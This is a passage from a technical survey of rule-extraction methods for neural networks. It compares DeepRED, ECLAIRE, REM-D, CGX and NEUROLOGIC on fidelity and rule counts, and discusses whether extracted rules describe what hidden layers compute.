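### DeepRED's tests in 2016

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks. They varied the settings that control when trees stop growing, the share of the training data that DeepRED could use, and the number of inputs they removed beforehand.

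| Network | Task | Neurons per layer | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | tell handwritten 1s from other digits | 784-10-5-2 | 4 of 21 |
| letter | recognise letters, reduced to two classes | 16-40-30-26 | 26 of 36 |
| artif-I | artificial rule that compares numerical features | 5-10-5-2 | 11 of 36 |
| artif-II | artificial rule that suits a decision tree | 5-10-5-2 | 23 of 36 |
| XOR | parity of eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 of 12 |

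About 46% of the runs ended without a result because they exceeded the memory limit or the 24-hour time limit. Nearly two-thirds of these failures came from MNIST and artif-I. The fidelity figures cover only the runs that finished.

DeepRED's best result was on the XOR network. Zilke and colleagues gave it 150 of the 256 possible inputs, and its rules also matched the network on the other 106. The rule set had 1,024 conditions, the minimum for ordinary rules. The pedagogical baseline, C4.5, never did better than guessing on unseen inputs. However, Zilke and colleagues had built this network by hand, and DeepRED later did no better than guessing on trained networks of the same shape.

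The two artificial tasks show that the baseline is a better choice than going through the hidden layers when a tree can learn the function directly from the inputs. In artif-I, a case can belong to the first class by having x3 > x4, x4 > x5 and x2 > 0. A tree can only approximate comparisons between numerical features, and DeepRED's best rules were much shorter than the baseline's and had higher fidelity. In artif-II, the single test x5 > 0.8 replaces those three conditions. DeepRED's fidelity was about the same as before, but the baseline's rules were now shorter and more faithful than DeepRED's.

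Giving DeepRED more examples improved the rules on XOR, but on letter and artif-II, fidelity often fell. Zilke and colleagues had expected more data to help, and they left the reason for the drop open. Larger trees may be part of the reason, since they add conditions, and the rules for each condition can introduce errors.

### The effect of removing inputs first

In some runs, Zilke and colleagues used RxREN's method to remove inputs before extraction, letting the network's accuracy fall by up to 5% or 10%. In eight of 13 cases, extraction succeeded only because of this step. No run on MNIST, which has 784 inputs, finished without it.

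Removing inputs also made the rules shorter. They had fewer conditions than without pruning in every comparison at the 5% setting and in most at the 10% setting. The effect on fidelity depended on the network. On artif-I, the 10% setting gave both the shortest and the most faithful rules. On MNIST, it removed too much, and fidelity was far lower than at 5%. On letter, fidelity showed no clear pattern.

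A fall in the network's accuracy also limits fidelity. If removing inputs lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, the reduced network must disagree with the original on at least 10% of the examples. Rules that imitate the reduced network perfectly would then have at most 90% fidelity to the original. Pruning can still raise fidelity overall, probably because the trees can no longer split on irrelevant inputs.

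### ECLAIRE, REM-D and pedagogical rules

In 2021, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with other methods on six tasks. One was to compute the XOR of two rounded features out of ten. Two used activity from about 1,000 genes to predict breast cancer subtypes (MB-ER and MB-HIST), and two separated signals from background in particle physics (MAGIC and MiniBooNE). The last was to recognise the 26 letters. The networks had between two and five hidden layers.

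They split each dataset into five parts and used each part once as the test set. The pedagogical method was C5.0 trained on the network's outputs. The table gives average fidelity, number of rules and running time.

| Task | Pedagogical C5.0 | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.2%, 3,337 rules, 116 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
| MB-ER | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 1,573 rules, 155 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
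| MB-HIST | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.4%, 71 rules, 129 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| MAGIC | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.1%, 3,617 rules, 356 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 87.3%, 1,183 rules, 2,981 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
| Letters | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.0%, 13,144 rules, 1,576 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE matched or beat REM-D's fidelity on every task and was always faster. A version of DeepRED that uses C5.0 had nearly the same fidelity as REM-D on every task. Among the two-class tasks, ECLAIRE's lead was largest on MiniBooNE, whose network has five hidden layers. Errors accumulating from layer to layer could explain this, but the trees also differed. To finish in time, REM-D could split only groups containing at least 2.5% of the data, while ECLAIRE could split groups as small as 0.08%.

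ECLAIRE's advantage over the pedagogical method was smaller. On the four tasks other than XOR and Letters, its fidelity was 0.1 to 2 points higher, but it needed two to ten times as many rules. On MiniBooNE, it was half a point more faithful but produced over 1,300 more rules and took 34 times as long. On Letters, the pedagogical method produced fewer rules, and they were more faithful.

In the XOR row, pedagogical C5.0 always gave the same answer. This doesn't necessarily show that an extractor must look inside the network, because C5.0 chooses one split at a time. In XOR data, each feature alone carries no information about the answer, so no first split looks useful. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had also switched on an option that discards features that look irrelevant, which may have removed the two that mattered.

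C5.0's failure on XOR is specific to that learner and its settings, since other learners do better without access to the network's hidden layers. In Trieu and Son's experiments, an ordinary tree trained on the same kind of data was 84.4% accurate. Hemker and colleagues found almost the exact thresholds with a purely pedagogical version of CGX.

The learner also mattered more than the strategy on Letters. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with CART, another tree algorithm, fidelity rose to 85.2% for the pedagogical method, with 1,094 rules, and to 85.3% for ECLAIRE, with 3,706 rules. A variant of ECLAIRE that treats the inputs as one more layer reached 88.8% with 4,800 rules, while REM-D reached only 11.1%.

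All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried a range of tree sizes for each method and reported results for the size that did best on the test data. An auditor who chose the size the same way would need separate data for an unbiased estimate.

### Why the rule counts vary so much

REM-D's rule counts varied so much between runs that their averages don't reflect a typical run. On XOR, it produced 3,337 rules on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 6,281. With only five runs, a spread this large means that one run produced more than three-quarters of all the rules. For example, one run with about 15,900 rules and four with about 200 each would give roughly these figures. On MB-ER and MAGIC, the standard deviation was also nearly twice the average.

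Multiplying out probably causes this by amplifying small differences between trees. ECLAIRE avoids that step, and its standard deviation was well below its average on every task. For methods that multiply out, the median run or the full list of counts would be more informative than the average.

On XOR, only two of the ten features determine the answer. ECLAIRE's rules rarely used the other eight, but a large share of REM-D's and DeepRED's rules did, including many of REM-D's additional rules.

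ECLAIRE's own rule sets can be made much smaller. On MiniBooNE, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues halved the number of rules by running the extraction on half the training data, and fidelity fell by no more than 0.5 points. They could also drop the least reliable quarter of the rules for hidden layers with little loss.

### Newer comparisons

More recent methods need far fewer rules on the same tasks. *Extracting Interpretable Hierarchical Rules from Deep Neural Networks’ Latent Space* (2023) introduces EDICT, which uses a hierarchy of decision trees to find concepts the network has learned. In tests on several datasets, EDICT was faster than earlier decompositional methods and produced more interpretable rules, with competitive fidelity.

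A 2025 comparison in *NEUROLOGIC* covers four of ECLAIRE's tasks. The NEUROLOGIC method learns rules from a single hidden layer, which is the last one in this comparison. The table gives fidelity, number of rules and total number of conditions, which for NEUROLOGIC is the number of rules multiplied by their average length.

| Task | ECLAIRE | CGX | NEUROLOGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%, 87 rules, 263 conditions | 92.4%, 4 rules, 10 conditions | 90.3%, 11 rules, 73 conditions |
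| MB-ER | 94.7%, 48 rules, 138 conditions | 94.7%, 6 rules, 22 conditions | 92.7%, 6 rules, 21 conditions |
| MB-HIST | 89.4%, 30 rules, 75 conditions | 89.1%, 5 rules, 28 conditions | 92.0%, 4 rules, 10 conditions |
| MAGIC | 87.4%, 392 rules, 1,513 conditions | 91.5%, 7 rules, 12 conditions | 90.8%, 6 rules, 22 conditions |

On MAGIC, CGX was four points more faithful than ECLAIRE with about one-fiftieth of the rules. Within each method, fidelity may trade off against size as the settings allow larger or smaller trees, but a better method can improve both at once.

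The original table in *NEUROLOGIC* seems to exaggerate that method's advantage. Its column for average rule length lists 27.8 for CGX on MB-HIST and 2.7 for NEUROLOGIC, but the figures for the older methods are apparently total conditions across all rules. For example, it lists 263 for ECLAIRE on XOR, which is the 87 rules multiplied by the average length of 3.03 that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported. If CGX's figure is also a total, its rules on MB-HIST have about 5.3 conditions each, twice as many as NEUROLOGIC's rather than ten times. CGX uses fewer conditions in total on XOR and MAGIC, NEUROLOGIC uses fewer on MB-HIST, and the two are about equal on MB-ER.

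ECLAIRE's fidelity figures in this comparison are also identical to those in the 2021 paper. If they were taken from it, the methods were applied to different trained networks, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The networks in these comparisons are still small. *Bern2Edge* (August 2026) uses ECLAIRE's MAGIC network, which has 112 hidden neurons, as its reference.

The rule sets are much bigger for larger networks that classify images. *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from networks based on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Each rule must match the network on all the training images it covers, and the method adds rules until every training image is covered, so fidelity on the training images is 100%. The table gives the results on test images.

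| Images | Rules | Fidelity | Images that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,825 | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| Faces, happy or not (FER2013) | 7,277 | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 22,233 | 76.6% | 24.4% |

When no rule covers an image, Boutay and colleagues use the network's own answer and count it as agreement. If these cases are not counted as agreement, the rules matched the network on only 52% of the CIFAR-10 test images, or 69% of those that some rule covered. An average CIFAR-10 rule covered six of the 50,000 training images, which means many of the rules describe a few particular pictures. On MNIST, the average was 473 out of 60,000. Each result comes from a single run because extraction was slow, taking about 52 hours on 48 processors for CIFAR-10.

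More rules don't always mean higher fidelity for graph networks either. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. AXSGC builds its rules from small sets of features that guarantee the network's answer for a node. LogicXGNN is the baseline, and both methods use trees of the same depth.

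| Dataset | AXSGC | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7%, 77 rules | 78.6%, 318 rules |
| Citeseer | 83.5%, 72 rules | 76.6%, 445 rules |
| PubMed | 99.9%, 31 rules | 69.7%, 153 rules |

On three datasets, AXSGC was more faithful than LogicXGNN and used about a quarter as many rules or fewer. On a fourth, artificial dataset, both methods were perfectly faithful, with six rules for AXSGC and four for LogicXGNN.

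### What a fidelity figure leaves out

High fidelity can be easy to reach when one class is much more common than the other. In MB-HIST, 91.3% of patients have the same tumour type, so predicting that type for everyone would be right more often than any of the three rule sets in the 2021 comparison, and slightly more often than the network. All three had a fidelity of about 89%, but they differed on AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 50% whatever the class sizes. ECLAIRE scored 77.4%, REM-D 74.5% and the pedagogical method 72.5%. Fidelity should therefore be compared with the fidelity of a rule that always gives the network's most common answer, or reported separately for each class.

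Some papers report only accuracy, not fidelity. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), extracted 14 pedagogical rules from a network that diagnoses breast cancer, then tried removing rules in various ways. The network was 94% accurate, the full rule set 89%, and a selection of four rules 92%. The paper describes the four rules as a compact approximation of the network and defines fidelity, but gives no figure for it. Based on accuracy alone, the four rules could agree with the network on 86% to 98% of cases and the 14 rules on 83% to 95%, so the four rules may be either more or less faithful than the full set.

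*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that papers on extracting rules from collections of decision trees also usually compare predictive performance and neglect fidelity. It argues against judging a method at a single point on the trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. With a curve of fidelity against size, such as Zilke and colleagues plotted for DeepRED, a reader can choose a size and then compare methods at that size.

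Even a careful fidelity figure applies only to inputs like those in the test set. A 2026 method, also called *NeuroRule*, evolves rule sets to imitate a network, and its developers tested it on three clinical datasets. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on familiar data, but they were more accurate on data unlike the training data. The developers suggest that the rules had captured underlying principles. Because the rules were more accurate on the unfamiliar data, they must have disagreed with the network on some of those patients, and an auditor who trusted the rules would miss mistakes that the network makes on such cases.

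Correlated features cause a related problem. Suppose two genes are always active together in the data, and the network uses only the second. A rule that tests the first gene instead will have perfect fidelity on that data, but it will fail for a patient in whom only one of the genes is active. Hemker and colleagues object to relying on fidelity alone for this reason. They also rank the input features by importance in the rules and by importance to the network, and measure how well the two rankings overlap. CGX improved this overlap by 10% to 20%. The network's ranking is itself an estimate from the explanation methods SHAP and LIME, so a good match is only supporting evidence.

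They also object that tree-based methods can return different rules when run again on the same network. Two such rule sets may have the same fidelity but give different reasons for the same answer. CGX always returns the same rules for the same network.

### What a rule count leaves out

Zilke et al. and Espinosa Zarlenga et al. both use size to measure how understandable the rules are. Espinosa Zarlenga et al. call rule sets with fewer than 50 rules easy to inspect. Neither group asked people to work with the rules. A direct test would be to give people the rules and measure how accurately and quickly they predict the network's outputs on new cases.

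The size of a rule set can be a poor guide to how easy it is to understand. DeepRED's 1,024 conditions for parity look unreadable, but one sentence describes them all: the answer is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. The image rules of Boutay and colleagues have only three or four conditions each, but a reader who can check whether a typical condition holds still can't easily say what it means. Such a condition requires a small patch of the image to have at least a certain probability of belonging to a class, as calculated by another neural network. On CIFAR-10, this second network classified only 33% of patches correctly. One rule for recognising a truck includes a condition on how much a patch looks like part of a frog.

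How the rules combine also affects how easily a reader can apply them. In a DNF, a reader can stop at the first satisfied premise, because it settles the answer. ECLAIRE combines its rules by voting, so to predict an answer by hand, a reader has to check all 87 rules on XOR, or nearly 1,500 on MiniBooNE, and count the votes for each class. Explaining a single answer takes less work, because only the rules that apply matter, but it still involves more than one rule.

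Short rule sets can also be less robust. *CORTEX* (2025) compares rule extractors on networks with one and two hidden layers. Its own method produced fewer and shorter rules than all the others except RxREN, averaging 12 rules on a credit dataset. However, it scored lower on robustness than other tree-based methods.

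## Whether the rules describe what hidden layers compute

High fidelity means that the rules and the network usually give the same answer, but they may reach it in different ways. Decompositional extraction is meant to also show how the network reaches its answer, by revealing the intermediate concepts it uses. This works only if hidden neurons have short, accurate descriptions and the network uses those neurons as the rules describe.

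### Finding the best rule for one neuron

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested whether such descriptions exist by searching for the best M-of-N rule ("at least M of these N conditions hold") for neurons in every layer of trained networks.

A neuron needs a threshold before a rule can treat it as true or false. The method chooses the threshold with the highest information gain, meaning the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the network's predicted class. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) gives an example with a hidden neuron h = x2 − x1 and three test cases.

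| x1 | x2 | h | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |

The condition h ≥ 0 separates the two answers perfectly, so this is the condition to explain. The extractor then chooses the thresholds for x1 and x2 that most reduce uncertainty about h ≥ 0. The best threshold for x1 is 1, which reduces the average uncertainty from 0.92 bits to 0.67. The condition x2 ≥ 1 reduces it to zero.

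Next, the extractor sorts the neuron's inputs by the size of their weights and negates the conditions with negative weights. It considers only rules that require at least M of the conditions on the N heaviest inputs to hold, for every N and every M up to N. For a neuron with 128 inputs, this gives 8,256 rules, plus "always true" and "always false". Odense proves that the search finds the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are binary and every combination is equally common. This guarantee does not extend to correlated inputs, because a second heavy input that nearly always agrees with the first adds little information.

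Each rule gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

> error + β · complexity

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree. The complexity is based on the number of conditions in the rule's DNF, which is M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. Odense and d'Avila Garcez take the logarithm of this number and divide it by the largest value possible for that neuron. A single condition therefore has complexity 0, and the longest possible rule has complexity 1. The user sets β, the penalty for complexity.

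Odense's thesis lists four rules for a neuron that reads a 5 × 5 patch of an image. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows when each rule has the lowest score.

| Rule | Conditions in DNF | Complexity | Error | Best of the four when β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 60 | 0.227 | 6.1% | below 0.18 |
| 2 of 4 | 12 | 0.138 | 7.7% | 0.18 to 0.59 |
| 2 of 3 | 6 | 0.099 | 10.0% | 0.59 to 2.3 |
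| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 33.0% | above 2.3 |

### Results for each layer

The main experiment used three networks trained on MNIST digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 neurons, and a softmax output layer, which gives a probability for each digit. One network used ReLU in its convolutional layers and another used tanh. In the third, the hidden layers learned to reconstruct the input image, as an autoencoder, and the output layer was trained separately afterwards.

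Odense and d'Avila Garcez applied each layer's rules to the network's actual values from the layer below, so each layer's errors come only from its own rules and do not accumulate across layers.

| Layer | ReLU | Tanh | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional | more errors than the autoencoder at every complexity | 6.6% error at complexity 0.18, 8.4% at 0.048 | 6.1% error at complexity 0.144, 9.6% at 0.053 |
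| 128 neurons | much worse than the convolutional layers | much worse than the convolutional layers | better than in the other two networks |
| Output | short, accurate rules | short, accurate rules | no accurate rules at any complexity |

In the first and second convolutional layers, rules for the tanh network were much simpler than rules for the ReLU network with a similar error. In the autoencoder, the first layer was slightly easier to describe with rules than the second.

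The rules for the output layer of the networks trained in the usual way had an average complexity of 0.087 and an error of about 1.3%. The paper prints this error as 0.013%, but the percent sign is probably a mistake, since its table gives similar rules an accuracy of 98.7%.

A better search would probably not have made the rules much more accurate. On small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their rules with those of CORELS, a slower algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists. At similar complexity, the CORELS rules were only about 0.7 to 3 points more accurate. However, CORELS ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden neurons, so they could not make the comparison on the larger networks where their rules did worst.

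Odense's thesis gives results for the output layers of six networks. The table shows the complexity and accuracy of the rules, where accuracy means agreement with the output neurons.

| Data | No penalty (β = 0) | Mild penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of 40 people | 0.03, 100% | 0.024, 99.9% |
| MNIST digits | 0.7, 99.6% | 0.06, 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.28, 99.3% | 0.06, 98.8% |
| Car ratings | 0.18, 99.9% | 0.0, 99.7% |
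| DNA promoters | 0.9, 99.1% | 0.06, 96.4% |
| E. coli proteins | 0.145, 96.8% | 0.06, 96.5% |

For MNIST, where each output neuron has 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.06 corresponds to a rule such as "3 of 9". A complexity of 0.7 corresponds to more than 10²⁷ conditions in DNF. The mild penalty removed almost all of these and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a few hidden neurons largely determine each output.

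These accuracies are less impressive than they look because a rule that is always false would also score highly. The network outputs each digit for about a tenth of the images, so such a rule would match an MNIST output neuron about 90% of the time. With 40 people to identify instead of 10 digits, it would match about 97.5% of the time. The extracted rules are still clearly more accurate than this.

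Odense did not combine the layers' rules into one set, reasoning that the result could be no better than the rules for the least accurate layer. This may be too pessimistic, because an error in a hidden layer often doesn't affect the output. The hidden-layer results also average over neurons that the output rules don't mention. An extractor working backward from the output would need to describe only the few neurons those rules mention, and the experiments don't show whether these are easier to describe than the rest.

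Odense instead proposes using rules only for the output layer and explaining the hidden neurons that appear in those rules with pictures of the image regions that activate them.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

The poor results in hidden layers are most likely due to *distributed representation*, in which a network represents a concept by a pattern across many neurons. Each neuron then contributes to several concepts.

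Suppose u and v are two concepts, each either 0 or 1, and a layer has neurons h1 = u + v and h2 = u − v. No threshold on a single neuron recovers u. The condition h1 ≥ 1 means u ∨ v, h1 ≥ 2 means u ∧ v, h2 ≥ 0 means u ∨ ¬v, and h2 ≥ 1 means u ∧ ¬v. An extractor could describe all four conditions correctly without isolating u.

Here, two conditions recover the concept, since u is equivalent to h1 ≥ 2 ∨ h2 ≥ 1. If a layer mixes dozens of concepts across hundreds of neurons, a concept may have no short equivalent.

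Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many inputs to the layer of 128 neurons are individually too weak to be worth including in a rule but together have a large effect. They suggest that tanh networks are easier to describe because tanh levels off at both ends, which may leave fewer of these weak but relevant inputs.

The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Reducing a numerical neuron to one true/false condition also loses information, and Odense expects using several levels per neuron to improve accuracy but make the rules more complex. The autoencoder's results are also puzzling, because its hidden layers were generally easier to describe than the ReLU network's, but its output layer was much harder.

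### When a decision tree can be recovered

In the example, u is hard to express with thresholds but easy to compute as (h1 + h2) / 2. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) proves that weighted sums like this can be enough to extract a decision tree.

The theorem applies to networks that compute the same function as some decision tree with binary inputs. The steps of such a tree are the ANDs along its paths. If the tree tests x1 and then, when x1 is 1, tests x3, its steps include x1, ¬x1, x1 ∧ x3 and x1 ∧ ¬x3. The theorem assumes that for every step there is a list of weights w such that

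> w · φ(x) = 1 if input x satisfies the AND, and 0 otherwise

where φ(x) lists the values of all the network's neurons. The weights must not be too large: the length of w, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, can be at most τ. In the example above, the weights for u are ½ and ½, so their length is about 0.71.

Boix-Adserà calls this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. The algorithm uses it as follows:

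1. Start with an empty AND, which is always true.
2. Extend each AND on the list by one more condition, in every possible way.
3. For each new AND, look for a weighted sum of the neurons that approximates it on sample inputs. Drop the AND if this would take weights that are too large.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ANDs are as long as the tree is deep.
5. Estimate how often the network outputs 1 on inputs that satisfy each AND.
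6. Find the tree built from these ANDs that agrees with the network most often. An efficient method called dynamic programming does this by combining the best smaller trees.

By assumption, the steps of the true tree pass the test in step 3, so the algorithm keeps them. The main part of the proof shows that few other ANDs pass. With 100 inputs, there are about 2.4 billion ANDs of five conditions, too many to combine into trees. But ANDs of different conditions are very different functions, and one set of neurons can't represent many of them without large weights. Boix-Adserà proves that the number of ANDs of k conditions that pass is at most

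> 2^(3k+4) · τ² · B²

where B is the largest possible length of φ(x). This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial because the algorithm can ignore the deepest parts of the tree, which few inputs reach. For other distributions, the running time can also grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. This matters little for a balanced tree with 1,000 leaves, which has a depth of about 10. But a decision list with 30 tests is a tree with only 31 leaves and a depth of 30, and 2³⁰ is over a billion.

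Finding the tree without access to the hidden neurons is NP-hard in general, so the theorem describes a case where that access makes extraction much easier.

To test whether trained networks satisfy the assumption, Boix-Adserà generated five random trees of each depth over 100 binary inputs and trained a five-layer network on each tree. The test used a simplified version of the algorithm, which keeps a fixed number of the best ANDs at each depth.

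| Depth of tree | ANDs kept at each depth | Inputs on which the extracted tree was right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five trees |
| 4 | 50 | 87% to 100% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five trees |
| 5 | 50 | 81% to 91% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four trees, 97% for the other |

In the last row, the algorithm tested only about 0.02% of the possible ANDs. This is good evidence that these networks represented the steps of their trees. But Boix-Adserà trained them on functions that were small trees, and a network that classifies photographs may not compute anything close to a small tree.

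The extracted tree also doesn't show where in the network each step takes place, because φ(x) combines the neurons of all layers. A good weighted sum doesn't prove that the network uses it either, because the values in a layer may contain enough information to compute an AND even if no later layer computes it.

### Reading a formula from patterns in the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, look for distributed concepts in the weights. According to their theory, a network computes each part of a Boolean formula through a *feature channel*, a pattern of positive and negative weights across many neurons. Inputs that belong to the same part of the formula share a pattern. Different channels use some of the same neurons, so they interfere with each other, and a neuron studied alone may seem meaningless.

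For example, a network built for the formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) has five ReLU neurons and outputs 1 when their values add up to at least 2.

| Neuron | Value | Weights from a and b | Weights from c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| n2 | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| n3 | ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| n4 | ReLU(c + d − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| n5 | ReLU(c + d − 1) | 0 | 1 |

The rule for n3, "at least 2 of a, b, c and d", is correct, but it isn't part of the formula. If only a and c are 1, n3 turns on even though the formula is false. The other neurons stay off, so the total is 1 and the output is still correct.

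The formula is visible in the weights of each input across all five neurons. The weights from a are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the same as those from b, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between a's weights and c's is −0.67. Grouping inputs with similar weights pairs a with b and c with d, which are the two parts of the formula.

Adler and colleagues sort a network's weights and biases by sign and look for patterns across neurons. They use their theory to explain how networks compute Boolean expressions and suggest that it may also apply to other kinds of computation.

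As n3 shows, a neuron without a sensible rule of its own can still be part of a simple logical computation. Extractors that describe each neuron separately may therefore miss concepts present in the network. Such patterns are easiest to interpret in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a named input. In deeper layers, an extractor would first have to determine what the incoming values represent.

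### NEUROLOGIC

*NEUROLOGIC* builds rules from a single layer that the user chooses, so it doesn't describe one layer in terms of another. The paper rejects extracting and substituting rules layer by layer as too computationally intensive for modern networks.

For each class and each neuron in that layer, the method looks for the threshold t with the highest *purity*:

> share of the class with a value of at least t + share of all other examples with a value below t

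A perfect neuron has a purity of 2, and one that carries no information about the class has a purity of about 1. The method keeps the k neurons with the highest purity for each class, which gives k conditions, called hidden predicates in the paper. It then records which conditions hold for each example of the class. Every distinct pattern becomes a premise, and joining the premises with OR gives a DNF. If five examples produce the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101, the DNF has three premises of four conditions each. With 15 conditions, there can be up to 32,768 premises, so a decision tree learner reduces them to a smaller set.

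The last step, called grounding, describes the conditions in terms of the inputs. For tables of data, the method can train a decision tree for each condition or search for a formula, which may include arithmetic. On ECLAIRE's smaller tasks, the whole procedure took 1 to 17 seconds, while ECLAIRE took 6 to 240.

The developers also tested the method on DistilBERT, a Transformer language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters. It had been trained to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. They extracted a separate set of rules from each layer, with 15 conditions per class.

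| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Rules for all four classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.7% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 |

The model was 80.6% accurate, so the rules from the last layer were as accurate as the model, with only four to six conditions each on average. However, this measures accuracy on the true labels, not fidelity to the model. If the rules and the model made their mistakes on different tweets, they could agree on as few as 61% of all tweets.

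The rules predict the emotion, and a layer can do something useful, such as keeping track of grammar, without making the emotion easy to predict from single neurons. Low accuracy in the early layers therefore doesn't mean that the rules describe those layers badly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez asked a different question, which was how well rules could predict a neuron from the layer below. Both experiments had good results near the output, where a neuron's value is closely tied to a class.

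To link a rule's conditions to words, the developers mask one word of a tweet at a time and check whether any condition changes. The main rule for sadness depended mostly on common words such as "the", "I" and "of" in the first two layers, and on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression" in the last two. Using words found this way to identify sad tweets gave an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotion words. A score of about 0.5 still suggests that word lists capture only part of what makes the conditions true.

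The method is fast because it leaves out most of the network, so it doesn't explain how the chosen layer computes its values from the layer below, or how later layers turn them into an answer. ECLAIRE uses all the hidden layers but also loses the links between them. The rules from DistilBERT's last layer identify neurons that are good indicators of sadness, but they don't show how the first five layers contribute to those neurons' values.

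### Predicting a neuron and matching its computation

A rule can predict a neuron or an output perfectly without matching how the network computes it. In the tomato network, the output is "ripe" when n1 + n2 ≥ 1, and n1 and n2 have the same value for every possible tomato. The rule "ripe if n1 is 1" therefore has perfect fidelity, even though the network also uses n2.

Merging the duplicate neurons n1 and n2 shortens the rule "ripe if n1 ∨ n2" to "ripe if n1" without changing its answers, but the shorter rule no longer predicts what happens when someone changes one of the duplicates. For a red medium tomato, both neurons are 1. If n1 is forced to 0, the shorter rule predicts "not ripe", but the network still answers "ripe" because n2 is still 1. The longer rule predicts this correctly.

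Trees learned from recorded activations can also misdescribe a neuron when values are correlated, as with the two genes that are always active together. A tree may use a value that isn't an input to the neuron, so changing that value would have no effect on the neuron. An exact formula computed from a threshold neuron's weights doesn't have this problem.

Extracted rules can disagree with the network much more often on unusual inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial images, slightly altered so that the MNIST network misclassified all of them, and replaced its output layer with the extracted rules. The rules classified 376 of the images correctly. This may help make a classifier more robust, but it also means the rules disagreed with the layer they were supposed to describe on at least 37.6% of these images, compared with about 1% of ordinary ones.

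A direct test would change one hidden neuron and leave the others in its layer alone. For example, one could run the network on an input where h2 > 0.5 holds, replace h2 with its value from another input where the condition fails, and let the later layers compute a new answer. If the rules match the computation, changing the same condition in the rules should give the same answer. If only the network's answer changes, the rules have left out something that h2 does. If only the rules' answer changes, h2 may just be correlated with whatever the network uses.

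The masking test in *NEUROLOGIC* changes words rather than neurons, so it can show that a condition on a neuron depends on the word "sad", but not that DistilBERT uses that neuron to recognise sadness.

Changing a neuron can also create combinations of values that no real input produces, such as n1 = 0 and n2 = 1 in the tomato network. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can ignore these combinations, but an engineer who plans to correct the network by switching off a neuron needs rules that still hold after the change.
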